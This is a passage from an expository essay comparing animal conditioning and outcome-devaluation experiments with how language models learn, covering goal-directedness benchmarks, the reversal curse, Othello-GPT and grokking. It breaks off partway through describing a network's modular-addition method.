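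The dogs must have stored the connection between light and bell when it had no consequences for them. It is less clear when they combined it with the shock. During the test, the light may have made them expect the bell, and therefore the shock. Alternatively, the bell may have reminded them of the light during the shock training, so that the light also became a danger signal. In that case they had combined the two before the test, and the light only triggered a reaction they had already learned.

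### Making the reward worthless

Adams and Dickinson (1981) introduced a test that distinguishes the two explanations of the lever press. Rats earned one kind of food pellet by pressing a lever and received another kind without having to press. Later, with no lever present, the experimenters injected some rats with lithium chloride, which causes nausea, after they ate the kind they had earned, and injected the others after they ate the other kind. The rats then went back to the lever, which no longer produced pellets. Those that had an aversion to the pellets they had earned pressed less than the others.

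In this procedure, called *outcome devaluation*, no rat had ever felt sick after pressing the lever, so to press less, a rat had to combine what it had learned about the lever with what it had learned about the pellets. Adams reported in 1982 that rats that had earned 100 pellets before the devaluation pressed less, while rats that had earned 500 went on pressing about as much as rats whose food had not been devalued. The usual interpretation is that long practice had turned an action into a habit.

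Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, explain the contrast in terms of two ways to work out what an action is worth. A *stored value* is a running average of past rewards. After each action, the learner adjusts the value Q a little towards the reward *r* that it just received:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment. A *computed value* comes from a model of what the action leads to. The learner multiplies the probability P of each outcome by that outcome's current value V and adds up the results:

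value of the action = Σ P(outcome | action) × V(outcome)

Suppose pressing the lever produces a pellet 80 percent of the time and a pellet is worth 10. The computed value is 0.8 × 10 = 8. The stored value will also settle around 8, because that is the average reward per press. The two learners behave alike throughout training.

Now the experimenter makes the pellet worthless. The computed value becomes 0.8 × 0 = 0 before the rat presses the lever again. The stored value is still 8, because nothing in its formula refers to pellets. It can fall only when the rat presses and gets nothing of value. With α = 0.1, it falls to 7.2 after one such press and to about 2.8 after ten. If the effort of a press offsets 1 unit of value, the stored value drops below that only on the twentieth press.

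The experimenter gives no pellets during the test. Otherwise, a rat with only a stored value would taste one, dislike it and lower the value, and both kinds of rat would soon stop pressing. But any rat will eventually stop pressing a lever that produces nothing, so a decline in pressing doesn't show that a rat took the devaluation into account. The experimenter therefore has to compare rats whose food has become worthless with rats whose food is still good.

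The table shows both kinds of learner during the test, assuming that the planning rat revises its estimate of P after each useless press at the same rate, α = 0.1.

| Presses without a pellet | Stored value, food good or devalued | Computed value, food still good | Computed value, food devalued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.7 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 0 |
| 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |

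The two groups never differ when values are stored, but when values are computed they differ by 8 at the start and by only 1 after twenty presses. An experimenter who counts presses over a long session can therefore miss a difference that was clear in the first few minutes. Watson, O'Callaghan and colleagues warn in *Making habits measurable beyond what they are not* that the choice of time window can bias results in this way.

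Gillan and colleagues adapted the test for 90 people online, who paid a cent per choice for a chance to win gold or silver coins. Each choice usually led to one picture but led to another 30 percent of the time, and either picture might then pay a coin. What people did after the less likely picture paid a coin showed how they learned. Someone relying on stored values would tend to repeat the choice they had just made, while a planner would tend to switch, because the other choice was more likely to lead to that picture.

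After 200 trials, the experimenters stopped showing the results of choices and announced that the container for one colour of coin was full, so more coins of that colour would not increase anyone's pay. They also gave participants four seconds to grab coins from a display, to check that the announcement had worked. People who had shown more planning during training were better able to stop paying for the worthless coins.

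### Belief and desire without words

Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson proposed in *The Intentionality of Animal Action* (1990) that an animal's action is based on a belief and a desire if it meets two criteria. The *belief criterion* requires the action to depend on whether it causes the desired outcome. The *desire criterion*, which outcome devaluation tests, requires the action to depend on how much the animal currently values that outcome.

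To test for belief, an experimenter changes what the action causes. In an experiment Lynn Hammond published in 1980, thirsty rats pressed a lever for water. Hammond then delivered water just as often when they hadn't pressed. Water still followed a press as often as before, but pressing no longer made water more likely, and the rats pressed much less. On its own, this is weaker evidence than devaluation because the rats still received water after the change. A rat with one stored value for pressing and another for doing something else could have learned from experience that the two were now equal.

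Some behaviour that looks purposeful fails the belief criterion. In 1986, Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a food cup moved in the same direction as they did, at twice their speed. The chicks could get the food only by walking away from it, but they kept chasing it. This suggests that a chick in a farmyard would run towards its food whatever running achieved, even though it looks as though it believes running will get it there.

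One could object that a person dropped into such a world might also chase the cup for a while, since nearly everything she had learned about walking would mislead her. The criteria work better when the animal could plausibly learn about the change. They also set a fairly low standard compared with those in the philosophy of belief. A rat that meets both has information about one action and one outcome that it can combine with new information about that outcome, but it may not be able to use that information for anything else.

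### Failing the devaluation test

If an animal changes its behaviour as soon as an outcome is devalued, it must have had some information about that outcome. If it doesn't change, habit is only one of many possible explanations. Watson and colleagues point out that an animal may also press for worthless food because it is confused, because it never learned which action earns which food, or because it has noticed that the pellets have stopped and is trying things out.

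The evidence for a habit is that two groups don't differ significantly, but small experiments often miss real differences. Averages can also hide habits. Watson and colleagues describe a study of people working for food in which about two thirds responded roughly as often for the devalued food as for the valued one, but the remaining third were sensitive enough to the devaluation to make the group average look goal-directed.

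Even a sound demonstration that behavior is insensitive to devaluation doesn't establish why. Gillan and colleagues note that the test can't distinguish between a strong habit, weak planning, and a combination of the two. Watson and colleagues also discuss a proposal that repetition alone might build habits that contain no value. At the start of the test, such a habit would look the same as a stored value, because neither would reflect the devaluation.

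Garrett, Allan and Daw (2023), in *Model based control can give rise to devaluation insensitive choice*, show that even a pure planner can fail a devaluation test. Their simulated learner has no stored values, but it sorts its experiences into groups that it treats as having different hidden causes. A person does something similar if she gets food poisoning from the eggs at a hotel and still orders eggs at her usual café. She is planning and knows about the bad eggs, but she attributes the bad experience to the hotel. In the simulations, insensitivity to devaluation appeared after long training, as it does in real animals. The learner also still avoided the devalued food in a separate consumption test, the usual check that a devaluation has worked.

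This doesn't show that the overtrained rats were planners. Watson and colleagues cite experiments in which damage to one part of a rat's striatum, a structure deep in the brain, made its behaviour insensitive to devaluation, and damage to a neighbouring part restored the sensitivity. Two separate circuits would naturally explain these results. But this evidence came from damaging the brain, and the lever presses alone would not have settled the question.

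A devaluation test is therefore more informative when the subject stops than when it continues, in language models as in animals. A model that stops pursuing a worthless outcome, while a control copy continues, has combined information about which action produces the outcome with the information that the outcome is now worthless. A model that continues may be acting on reflex, but it may also have misunderstood the task or assumed that the news applied elsewhere.

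### Devaluing something for a language model

*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) proposes a devaluation experiment for AI agents, which has not been run. Its motivation is compulsive behaviour, where researchers disagree about whether patients have overly strong habits or weak goal-directed control. One copy of an agent would train briefly to earn rewards by responding to cues, and an identical copy would train for much longer. The experimenter would then devalue an outcome, either by silently setting its reward to zero in a separate phase or by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless. The final test would give no feedback, as with the rats.

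The silent method is closer to the animal experiment, but it requires an outcome that the model can observe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the model never observes its reward, so setting the reward to zero without changing the prompt gives it no new information to combine with what it has learned. One observable outcome would be blue tokens that the model earns in one task and exchanges in another. If the exchange stops giving anything for blue tokens, a planner should stop earning them before it has had an unrewarded trial in the first task.

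An announcement is easier to arrange, but its effect is harder to interpret because language models have read many texts in which somebody learns that money or tickets have become worthless and stops collecting them. If an agent reads "blue tokens are now worthless" and stops earning them, the word "worthless" may have triggered a stock response. Schulz and Scheuber call this kind of explanation extrapolation from training text. They illustrate it with a published experiment in which GPT-4 gave more anxious answers to a questionnaire after reading about a trauma and less anxious ones after reading a relaxation text. When asked what a person would score, three models from other developers predicted the direction and size of these changes.

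Schulz and Scheuber suggest checking for this with a *told copy*, the original model given a description of the training history in its prompt instead of undergoing that training. If the told copy behaves like the trained model, the experiment can't distinguish the effects of training from the effects of reading about it. If it behaves differently, the training had an effect that reading about it did not, provided the experimenter has shown on another task that the copy can use such descriptions.

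This worry matters more for Schulz and Scheuber than for telling reflex from knowledge. They want to know whether a machine shares a process with human patients, and a model that works out from general reading how people treat worthless coins may not share it. But such a model might still be using represented information about the coins. Experimenters can rule out a crude trigger by changing the announcement. An agent that responds only to the word "worthless" will also stop earning blue tokens when the announcement concerns green ones, and will carry on when the experimenter says that the only shop that took blue tokens has closed.

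An agent can solve a simple task in many ways, so Schulz and Scheuber don't rely on its actions alone. They would also test whether it knows which response earns which outcome, and switch off the network's connection from cue to response. If strong habits explain the failure, it should appear only after long training, the agent should still know the outcomes, and switching off the connection should restore its sensitivity. If the cause is weak control by goals, the length of training should matter little, the agent should know the outcomes poorly, and switching off the connection shouldn't help. This last test requires that the two parts of the network can be separated, which can't be assumed for a language model.

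### Conditioning within a conversation

A third of the 300 test items in *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) imitate classical conditioning, in which an animal learns that one event signals another. Over four turns of a conversation, a signal such as a keyword or a file type repeatedly accompanies a failure. After two unrelated turns, the signal returns, and a language model acting as judge checks whether the tested model's first response avoids the failure. The other items test whether the model still follows a newly taught procedure after distractions and whether the theme of an earlier text influences its later writing.

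DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the 17 models, with 65.3 percent overall, and OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 63.0 percent. Models did far better when they had to acquire a preference (75.0 percent) than when they had to hold back from doing something (17.6 percent). Developers have since released stronger models, so these scores may be out of date.

Qin and colleagues describe their subject as unconscious adaptation and automatic behaviour, but their design doesn't establish either. The conversations are only about 500 tokens long, so the record of the failures is still in the prompt when the signal returns. If a model avoids a tool after reading that the tool failed four times, it may have formed something like a reflex, or it may have drawn a sensible conclusion from the record. If it tries the tool again, it may have treated the failures as temporary.

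Adding a devaluation-style step would help separate these possibilities. Before the signal returns, the experimenter could mention that an engineer has repaired the tool. A model that had used the failures as evidence should then try the tool, while one with a response tied to the tool's name should still avoid it. In a matched conversation, the engineer would repair a different tool, and the model should still avoid the original one.

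### A key with no door

Other researchers have tried to measure directly how far language models act for the sake of a goal. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare a model's actual result with the result it could have got by fully using its abilities:

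goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with its abilities − random result)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It can measure the blocks, but the measurements are noisy, so it should repeat them. Random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, the model's measuring skill would allow 18 cm, and it manages 17 cm. It has gained 2 cm of a possible 3 cm over random choice, so its score is 2/3. A model with poor measuring skill can still score 1 if it does as well as that skill permits.

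Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, and most scored below 1. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was one step in a larger task, although they could estimate heights well when that was the whole task. The score measures effort, and the test never changes the value of the outcome, so a model with a strong habit of measuring everything many times could score very well. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this problem for one of their additional measures, the number of times a model measures a single block. A model can get stuck repeating the same output, and the count doesn't distinguish habitual from deliberate repetition.

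Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, come closer to a devaluation test. They had GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, move through grids of open squares and walls towards a goal. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance, which suggests it wasn't relying on a particular layout. In some grids a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, and it reached the goal every time.

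Arghal and colleagues then removed the door. The key now opened nothing, so its computed value was zero. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them, the model collected the key in 67 percent of runs. It reached the goal slightly less often than in matching grids without a key (71 against 76 percent), although taking the path with the key was not in itself a mistake.

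Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games and doesn't always suppress this association. If so, the model has both something like a habit and something like a plan, and it usually follows the plan. But the experimenters didn't train the attraction to keys themselves, so they can't say how it arose.

They also used probes, which are small classifiers that read information from the model's activations. Before the model began to reason, a probe could identify the contents of about 70 percent of the squares, but it located the model's position and the goal only roughly. On average, 58 percent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the map the probe recovered. This supports the idea that the model was pursuing the goal with an imprecise map, though with only four directions to choose from, some wrong moves would be right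 even on an irrelevant map.

A probe shows that information is present, but Harding's criteria for a representation also require the model to use it. The evidence of use was weak. Arghal and colleagues changed the model's choice of moves only when they altered the activations in every layer at once, either at the tokens that describe the grid or just before the model chose its move. They saw no effect when they altered a single layer at the kind of place where the probes had worked.

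### Facts that work in one direction

Someone who learns that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space can also say who the first woman in space was. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, found that language models often can't do this with what they have learned in training. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", each in 30 wordings that kept the same order. The largest version answered 96.7 percent of new questions correctly when they gave the description and asked for the name, but only 0.1 percent when they gave the name and asked for the description.

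For facts in which the name came first, the researchers gave the model the description and found that the probability of the right name was no higher than that of a random name from the same training set. The failure was therefore more than a refusal to answer. Other model sizes, more data and examples of other facts in both orders didn't help.

Their test with real people is less conclusive. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79 percent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 percent of the time. It could say that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, for example, but not who her son is. Nobody outside OpenAI knows which sentences GPT-4 was trained on, and OpenAI may have trained it to avoid questions about private individuals. The test also asked for the child only in pairs where GPT-4 had already named the parent, so success in the first direction was guaranteed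 for those pairs.

Not every sentence can be reversed, and a model that reversed all of them would also be relying on a shortcut. "Paris is a city" doesn't make "a city is Paris" a good answer to any question. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore restricts the term "reversal curse" to pairs in which the second statement follows from the first, such as "A is B's mother" and "B is A's child".

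Models have little trouble reversing a fact that is in the prompt. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on invented celebrities, mainly with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. After fine-tuning, the model got almost none of the reversed questions right. The original model got nearly all of them right when the whole training set was in its prompt. Since the model could reverse statements it was reading, the limitation lay in how fine-tuning had stored the facts.

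Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025), in *Latent learning*, compare this with Tolman's rats. The sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" contains the answer to "Who taught Aristotle?", just as a walk through a maze contains the location of food that the rat doesn't yet want. They distinguish four situations:

| | "Plato taught Aristotle" is in the prompt | The sentence appeared only in training |
|---|---|---|
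| "Who did Plato teach?" | Model succeeds | Model succeeds |
| "Who taught Aristotle?" | Model succeeds | Model usually fails |

The first three successes show that the model has stored the fact and can reverse such facts. It therefore fails in the fourth case because it doesn't put the two together, as the rats managed to do on the twelfth day.

To test this while controlling everything the models had read, the researchers trained small models from scratch. In one experiment, the models learned thousands of codebooks, each assigning output symbols to 40 input symbols. For some codebooks, certain pairs appeared in the definition but never in the examples of encoded messages. The models could recite these definitions, and they could encode a message correctly if the definition was in the prompt. Without it, they almost always failed on the pairs they had never seen in use. O'Neill and colleagues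 found the same gap between reciting and using for invented facts.

They also built a machine version of the maze. An agent learned to find 15 of the 20 objects in each maze and often passed the other five on the way. When they asked it to find one of those five, it did much worse than on the 15 it had been trained to find, although it found some by exploring.

Performance on the reversals and codebooks rose from near zero to a high level when the experimenters put the relevant training document in the prompt, along with some irrelevant ones. Performance in the maze also improved but stayed well below the level for trained objects. This method assumes that something has already picked out the right document, which is itself a hard problem. The models also needed examples of reversal in training. Those that had never seen a forward and a reversed statement together in one training document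 got only about 12 percent of the held-out reversals right, even with the relevant document in the prompt.

Some results suggest that models can show latent learning. The *Latent learning* paper describes an experiment where models learned from one set of documents that a company called Latent AI makes the chatbot Pangolin, and from another that Pangolin answers in German. When asked to reply as Latent's AI, they sometimes answered in German. The experiment has the same structure as Brogden's with the light and the bell. Lampinen and colleagues respond that a chain of associations might be enough to produce the answer, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. But Brogden's dogs may also have relied only on a chain of associations, so it seems unfair to call the same performance latent learning in dogs but not in models.

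Models also did better when a fact belonged to a larger body of connected facts. The study of fine-tuning included a made-up system of 110 categories with nonsense names, modelled on real animals and objects. Fine-tuned models answered reversed questions about this system at rates above chance, possibly because they could infer the answers from other facts. If a model has learned that eagles have wings and that birds have wings, it may link eagles with birds without reversing "birds include eagles". In pretraining text, most well-known facts belong to such a body of facts and often appear in both directions.

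The way a model learns explains much of the effect. A model that predicts text from left to right, trained on "Uriah Hawthorne composed 'Abyssal Melodies'", is trained to predict the title from the name, but not the name from the title. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, therefore trained models on each text in both directions, keeping names intact, and performance on reversals improved greatly. Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences of the training facts, and added these to the training data. Fine-tuning then worked about as well on the reversed celebrity questions as putting the facts in the prompt.

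A fact that a model can use in only one direction may still be more than a reflex. GPT-3 answered questions about the invented composers in wordings it had never seen, so its answers weren't tied to a single cue. People also store some things in one direction. Few can say at once which letter comes before R, but most can work it out by reciting the alphabet until they reach R. A language model that writes out its reasoning could similarly find Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son by listing famous actors and recalling each one's mother until it reached her name. That would put the fact into its prompt, where the model can use it in either direction.

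## What gradient descent builds

Fine-tuning can store a fact in a form that a model is then unable to use, as happened with the reversed sentences about invented composers. A sceptic may suspect that this is no accident, and that training of this kind could never produce anything but reflexes. The suspicion can be written out as an argument:

1. Gradient descent rewards a network only for outputs that match its training text.
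2. Rewarding outputs in this way is conditioning.
3. Conditioning produces only links between stimuli and responses.
4. So a language model has only learned reflexes.

Some well-known criticisms of language models come close to this argument. In 2021 Emily Bender and colleagues described a model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data. Yetman points out that this may be only a description of the models' task, or it may be a claim that they do the task by drawing from a stored list. The argument above is an attempt to infer the second claim from the first by appealing to conditioning.

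### What the loss rewards

In pretraining, it is nearly true that only outputs count. The loss, −ln *p*, depends only on *p*, the probability the network gave to the actual next token. A network that works from a list and one that works from a map get the same loss if they give the same probabilities.

The training text is far too large for a network to store whole, so the network does better if it can work some of it out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* argues that representing the world can be a means to predicting words. Suppose a physics textbook asks how far a stone falls in three seconds. A network that has learned only that such problems end in a number followed by "metres" will predict the number badly. One that can calculate the distance will do better, including when the next problem changes the time to four seconds.

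Beckmann and Queloz describe the limit of this pressure. A network will learn to tell the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge if that improves its predictions, but not otherwise, because a map lowers the loss only by improving predictions.

Developers also often add a second term to the loss, called *weight decay*, which penalises large weights:

total = prediction loss + penalty rate × sum of the squared weights

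With this term, two networks that give the same outputs can have different total losses, so training can favour one way of producing an answer over another. It is therefore not strictly true that gradient descent rewards only outputs, and this mattered in one experiment described below.

### What animals learn in conditioning

The comparison with conditioning is better than many defenders of language models would like. In 1972 Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule for how an animal learns that a signal predicts, say, a shock:

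change in V = learning rate × (λ − total V)

V is how strongly the signal predicts the shock, λ is the strength that the shock can support, and "total V" is the sum of the predictions of all the signals present. The animal learns in proportion to its surprise, and a language model does much the same. Gradient descent pushes up the score of the correct token in proportion to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave that token, so the push is 0.5 when *p* is 0.5 and only 0.01 when *p* is 0.99. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto pointed out in 1981 that the Rescorla-Wagner rule is essentially a rule engineers already used to train single-layer networks.

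A language model has many layers, though, and gradient descent changes the weights in all of them. It therefore changes which internal states the network forms, whereas Rescorla and Wagner's rule adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of signals.

The weakest part of the argument is its picture of animals. By 1988, psychologists had largely abandoned the idea that conditioning produces only stimulus-response links, but Rescorla complained that year in *Pavlovian Conditioning: It's Not What You Think It Is* that textbooks still taught it and colleagues in other fields still believed it. His complaint apparently still applies, since *O Lugar do Condicionamento Pavloviano na Análise do Comportamento* (Benvenuti, Bernardy and colleagues, 2026) translates the paper into Portuguese and presents it as a correction of widespread misunderstandings.

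In his best-known experiment, from 1968, Rescorla gave rats shocks during 40 percent of the periods in which a tone sounded. Some of the rats received no other shocks, while others were just as likely to be shocked when there was no tone. Both groups experienced the tone and shock together equally often, but only the first group, for which the tone predicted shocks, became afraid of it. Leon Kamin found something similar when he taught rats that a noise meant a shock and then added a light to the noise. The rats learned almost nothing about the light, an effect psychologists call *blocking*. The rule explains why. If the noise already fully predicts the shock, λ − total V is zero, so there is no surprise from which the rats can learn about the light.

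Rescorla's rule reproduces both of these results just by adjusting the strength of each signal, without any picture of the world. The results are therefore weak evidence that animals build such a picture, though they are sometimes taken to show it and Rescorla did call the animal an "information seeker". The animals' behavior is better evidence. A shock makes a rat jump, but a tone that predicts a shock makes it freeze, so the rat hasn't simply transferred its old reflex to a new trigger. John Pinel and Dallas Treit reported in 1978 that rats shocked by a prod on the wall of their cage pushed bedding over the prod.

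In a 1975 devaluation test, Peter Holland and Rescorla taught rats that a signal meant food, then put them off the food, in one version by spinning them at high speed after they ate. The rats responded less to the signal afterwards, so it must have brought to mind something about the food. For other rats, the experimenters paired a second signal only with the first, never with food itself. Responses to this second signal hardly changed when the food lost its value. Nearly the same procedure had produced information about an outcome in one case and something much closer to a bare reflex in the other, so calling a kind of training "conditioning" doesn't tell us which it has produced.

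### How an inner state gets its job

Fred Dretske's *Explaining Behavior* (1988) explains what learning leaves behind in an animal. Ludwig's *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* (1993) illustrates the account with a thermostat that turns on the heater when the temperature falls below 68 °F (20 °C). The fall in temperature is the *triggering cause*. It doesn't explain why the thermostat turns on the heater rather than the washing machine. Explaining that requires mentioning whoever wired the thermostat, which is the *structuring cause*.

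In an animal, learning connects internal states to behavior. Suppose some state in a bird's brain occurs only when a cat is near, and the bird learns to fly off when it is in that state. In Dretske's terms, the state *indicates* a cat, and learning has given it control over the bird's wings for that reason. From then on, the state has the function of indicating cats. It can fail at this function, for instance when a fox fur triggers it, and so it can misrepresent.

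The same story applies to a unit in a network that is active when a text is about France. Gradient descent strengthens the unit's connection to "Paris" because of what the unit's activity correlates with in the training text. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* treats training as a form of selection that can give inner states functions in this way. Weight changes aren't random as mutations are, but the paper argues that this doesn't matter, since with both processes it makes sense to say that a state works as it should or fails to.

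Ludwig objects that a belief does not control one particular movement. Like the weather forecast, a person's belief that somebody has insulted them could lead to many different actions, depending on what else they believe and want. But a state that learning has recruited for one movement can explain only that movement.

The bird's state is about cats, has a function and can be wrong, but it is still a learned reflex in the sense used here, because all it does is make the bird fly off. Dretske shows how a reflex can carry content, but not that learning produces anything more than reflexes. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to refute the sceptic with his account alone.

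Ludwig considers a repair in which learning recruits a state for a role in a larger system, so that the state's effects depend on which other states are present. He doubts that simple reinforcement could do this and sees no clear substitute. Gradient descent looks like a candidate, because it calculates each weight's effect given everything else that is active in the network, over a vast number of texts. If the France unit helps with texts about ministries, rivers and football teams, it will acquire connections that are useful in all of them, and its effect in each will depend on which other units are active. Ludwig also asks how learning could be sensitive to distant facts when rewards act only at the animal's surface. Some of this worry remains for language models, because their loss compares tokens only with other tokens. The France unit may have been recruited to track talk about France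 rather than France itself, though such a state could still be useful in many tasks.

Other critics doubt the whole approach. *Indication and adaptation* (1992) argues that Dretske's attempt to derive representation from correlation plus function fails, but that its failure points towards a better theory. Ludwig asks us to imagine a person who has existed for exactly five minutes. We would still explain what she does by her reasons, although she has no history of learning. Likewise, a model whose randomly generated weights happened to match a trained model's exactly would behave identically. Training can explain how a model came to hold information, but whether the model holds it depends on the finished network.

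### Games and colours it had not met

A multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12, as Yetman notes, but a method of multiplying can. So one way to find out what a network has learned is to test it on a problem that its training examples couldn't have contained.

In an experiment published in 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network, Othello-GPT, on millions of games of Othello. The network saw only lists of moves such as "A4, E6, B3", with no rules and no board. In Othello a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, so which moves are legal depends on everything that has happened in the game. At its best, the network chose a legal move 99.99 percent of the time. Othello has four possible opening moves, and the researchers then trained the network again without any games that began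 with one particular opening move, which removed about a quarter of all possible games. When they tested it on games with all four openings, 99.98 percent of its moves were legal.

Yetman argues that a look-up table can't explain this, because it would have no entries for the missing games. He is right about a table of whole games, but a table of smaller patterns is harder to rule out, because three white discs between a black disc and an empty square look the same whatever the opening move was. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* mentions later work which suggests that Othello-GPT picks its moves with thousands of very specific rules of this sort. But these rules apply to positions on the board, and the network receives only a list of moves, so it would still have to work out the position before it could use them.

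Yetman's other example is a test of colour words that Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick published in 2022. They gave GPT-3 sixty examples that matched a colour's name with its RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. All the examples came from one part of the colour range, and the model then had to name colours from another part. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with a chance baseline of 13 percent, measured by shuffling the codes at random.

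GPT-3 had surely seen many colour codes in its training text, so the researchers also *rotated* the colours. The rotation gave every colour the wrong code but preserved the relations between colours, so orange still lay between red and yellow. The model got 36 percent right, about the same as before, though it can't have read these pairings anywhere. The obvious explanation is that it had some information about how colours are related and fitted it to the new codes.

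A success rate of 36 percent is unimpressive, even allowing for strict scoring that counted "wine" as wrong when the answer was "dark red". Both experiments are also old; one used a toy network and the other a model from 2020. They still matter as counterexamples, because a single network that doesn't work from a table is enough to show that gradient descent can produce something other than tables.

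Sceptics such as the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati can still argue that models rely on *approximate retrieval*, the kind of matching that turned "kitty" into "chaton". Yetman replies that such matching still requires representation, but this doesn't address the sceptics' practical claim that answers should get worse as inputs become less like the training examples. In the Othello experiment, answers hardly got worse on such inputs, with illegal moves rising from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000.

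The missing games may well have resembled the others in containing the same arrangements of discs, but the lists of moves don't show those arrangements. Any two things can count as similar if we choose the features afterwards, so "approximate retrieval" predicts something definite only if its defenders say in advance which features matter. If the relevant feature is the position on the board, retrieving by similarity already requires the network to represent the board.

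The writer Ted Chiang made a related suggestion in 2023, when he compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. A JPEG is an image file that saves space by discarding detail. Yetman accepts the comparison, because predicting and compressing are mathematically the same problem. With a suitable code, a token that the model gives probability *p* takes up −log₂ *p* bits, so better predictions make the file smaller. A token predicted at 0.5 takes up 1 bit, and one predicted at 0.9 takes up about 0.15.

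There are different ways to compress data. Someone could shorten a list of the 144 products up to 12 × 12 by rounding them all to the nearest ten, which loses precision. They could also replace the list with a procedure for multiplying, which is exact and also works for 13 × 12. We can't tell which kind of compression a network has done just from knowing that it compresses its training text.

### Tables and shortcuts

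Gradient descent can build lookup tables. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed this by training image-recognition networks on pictures with random labels, so that one dog might be labelled "aeroplane" and the next "frog". The networks could only memorise which label went with which picture, and they learned them all. Networks of the same design, trained in the same way on the correct labels, did well on new pictures. Yetman also cites evidence that language models memorise text word for word more often when the models are large and when the text appears frequently in their training data.

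A network may learn a shortcut when a cruder pattern predicts the right answer nearly as well as the real one. The standard example is BERT, which tends to label one sentence as following from another if it reuses the other's words. Thomas McCoy and colleagues described this shortcut in 2019 and searched BERT's training set for pairs in which the second sentence used only words from the first. The shortcut gave the right answer for 2,158 of these pairs and the wrong one for 261, an accuracy of 89 percent.

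This is rather like what happened with Kamin's rats. Once a network has learned the crude rule, the 2,158 pairs that fit it produce little error and so little further learning. Only the 261 exceptions push the network towards something better, and they are far outnumbered by several hundred thousand other examples. McCoy and colleagues found that when they added many sentences that broke the rule, BERT learned to handle those kinds of sentences. The network was already capable of learning to do better, but its original training examples hardly required it.

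In a follow-up study, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2020), McCoy, Min and Linzen trained BERT for the same task a hundred times. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small part added for the task. On the usual test, all hundred copies scored about 84 percent. The researchers also tested them on pairs such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", where the first sentence does not imply the second. Some copies got these wrong every time, and the best was right 66 percent of the time. The copies had learned different things even though their training method, data and test scores were practically the same, so nobody could have predicted from the training method alone which ones would fail.

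### Adding numbers

Arithmetic is a good subject here because we know what a general method looks like. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for one in several open models, including Meta's Llama 3, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024). They instead found what they called a "bag of heuristics", in which many separate units each responded to a simple pattern in the numbers and raised the scores of answers that fitted it.

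Suppose the sum is 47 + 38. One unit responds to pairs of numbers of about this size and makes every answer from 80 to 90 more likely. Another responds when one number ends in 7 and the other in 8, and makes every answer ending in 5 more likely. Neither unit determines the answer alone, but 85 is the only answer that both make more likely.

It is hard to say whether this is a set of reflexes or a method. A full table for adding two-digit numbers needs 90 × 90 = 8,100 entries, while rules for the last digit need only 100, one for each pair of digits, and each rule helps with many sums. This reuse makes the model more like Evans's speaker, who understood 100 sentences by combining 20 entries, than like the tourist with the phrase list. But nothing guarantees that the rules cover every case, and the model may get sums wrong where a rule is missing, whereas a person who adds column by column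 wouldn't.

In a much simpler setting, Neel Nanda and colleagues (2023) watched a tiny language model go from memorising sums to calculating them. The sums used *modular addition*, which is addition on a clock face, so 9 + 5 = 2 on a twelve-hour clock. Their clock had 113 hours, giving 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and they trained the model on 30 percent of them, with weight decay. After about 1,400 passes through the training examples, the model got them all right but failed on the rest. For thousands of passes it seemed to make no progress. At around 10,000 it began to get the other sums right too, and soon it was nearly perfect. Researchers call this late shift *grokking*.

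When Nanda and colleagues took the finished network apart, they found that it was doing trigonometry:

1. It places each of the two numbers, *a* and *b*, on a circle by means of the sine and cosine of an angle. On a twelve-hour clock the angle would be 30° for each hour.
2. It finds the position of *a* + *b* on the circle without adding the numbers directly, with a formula from school mathematics: cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*), where *w* is the angle per hour.
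3. It gives each possible answer *c* the score cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which is highest when *c* is the right answer.
4. It does this on several circles with different angles per hour, adds up the scores and picks the highest.

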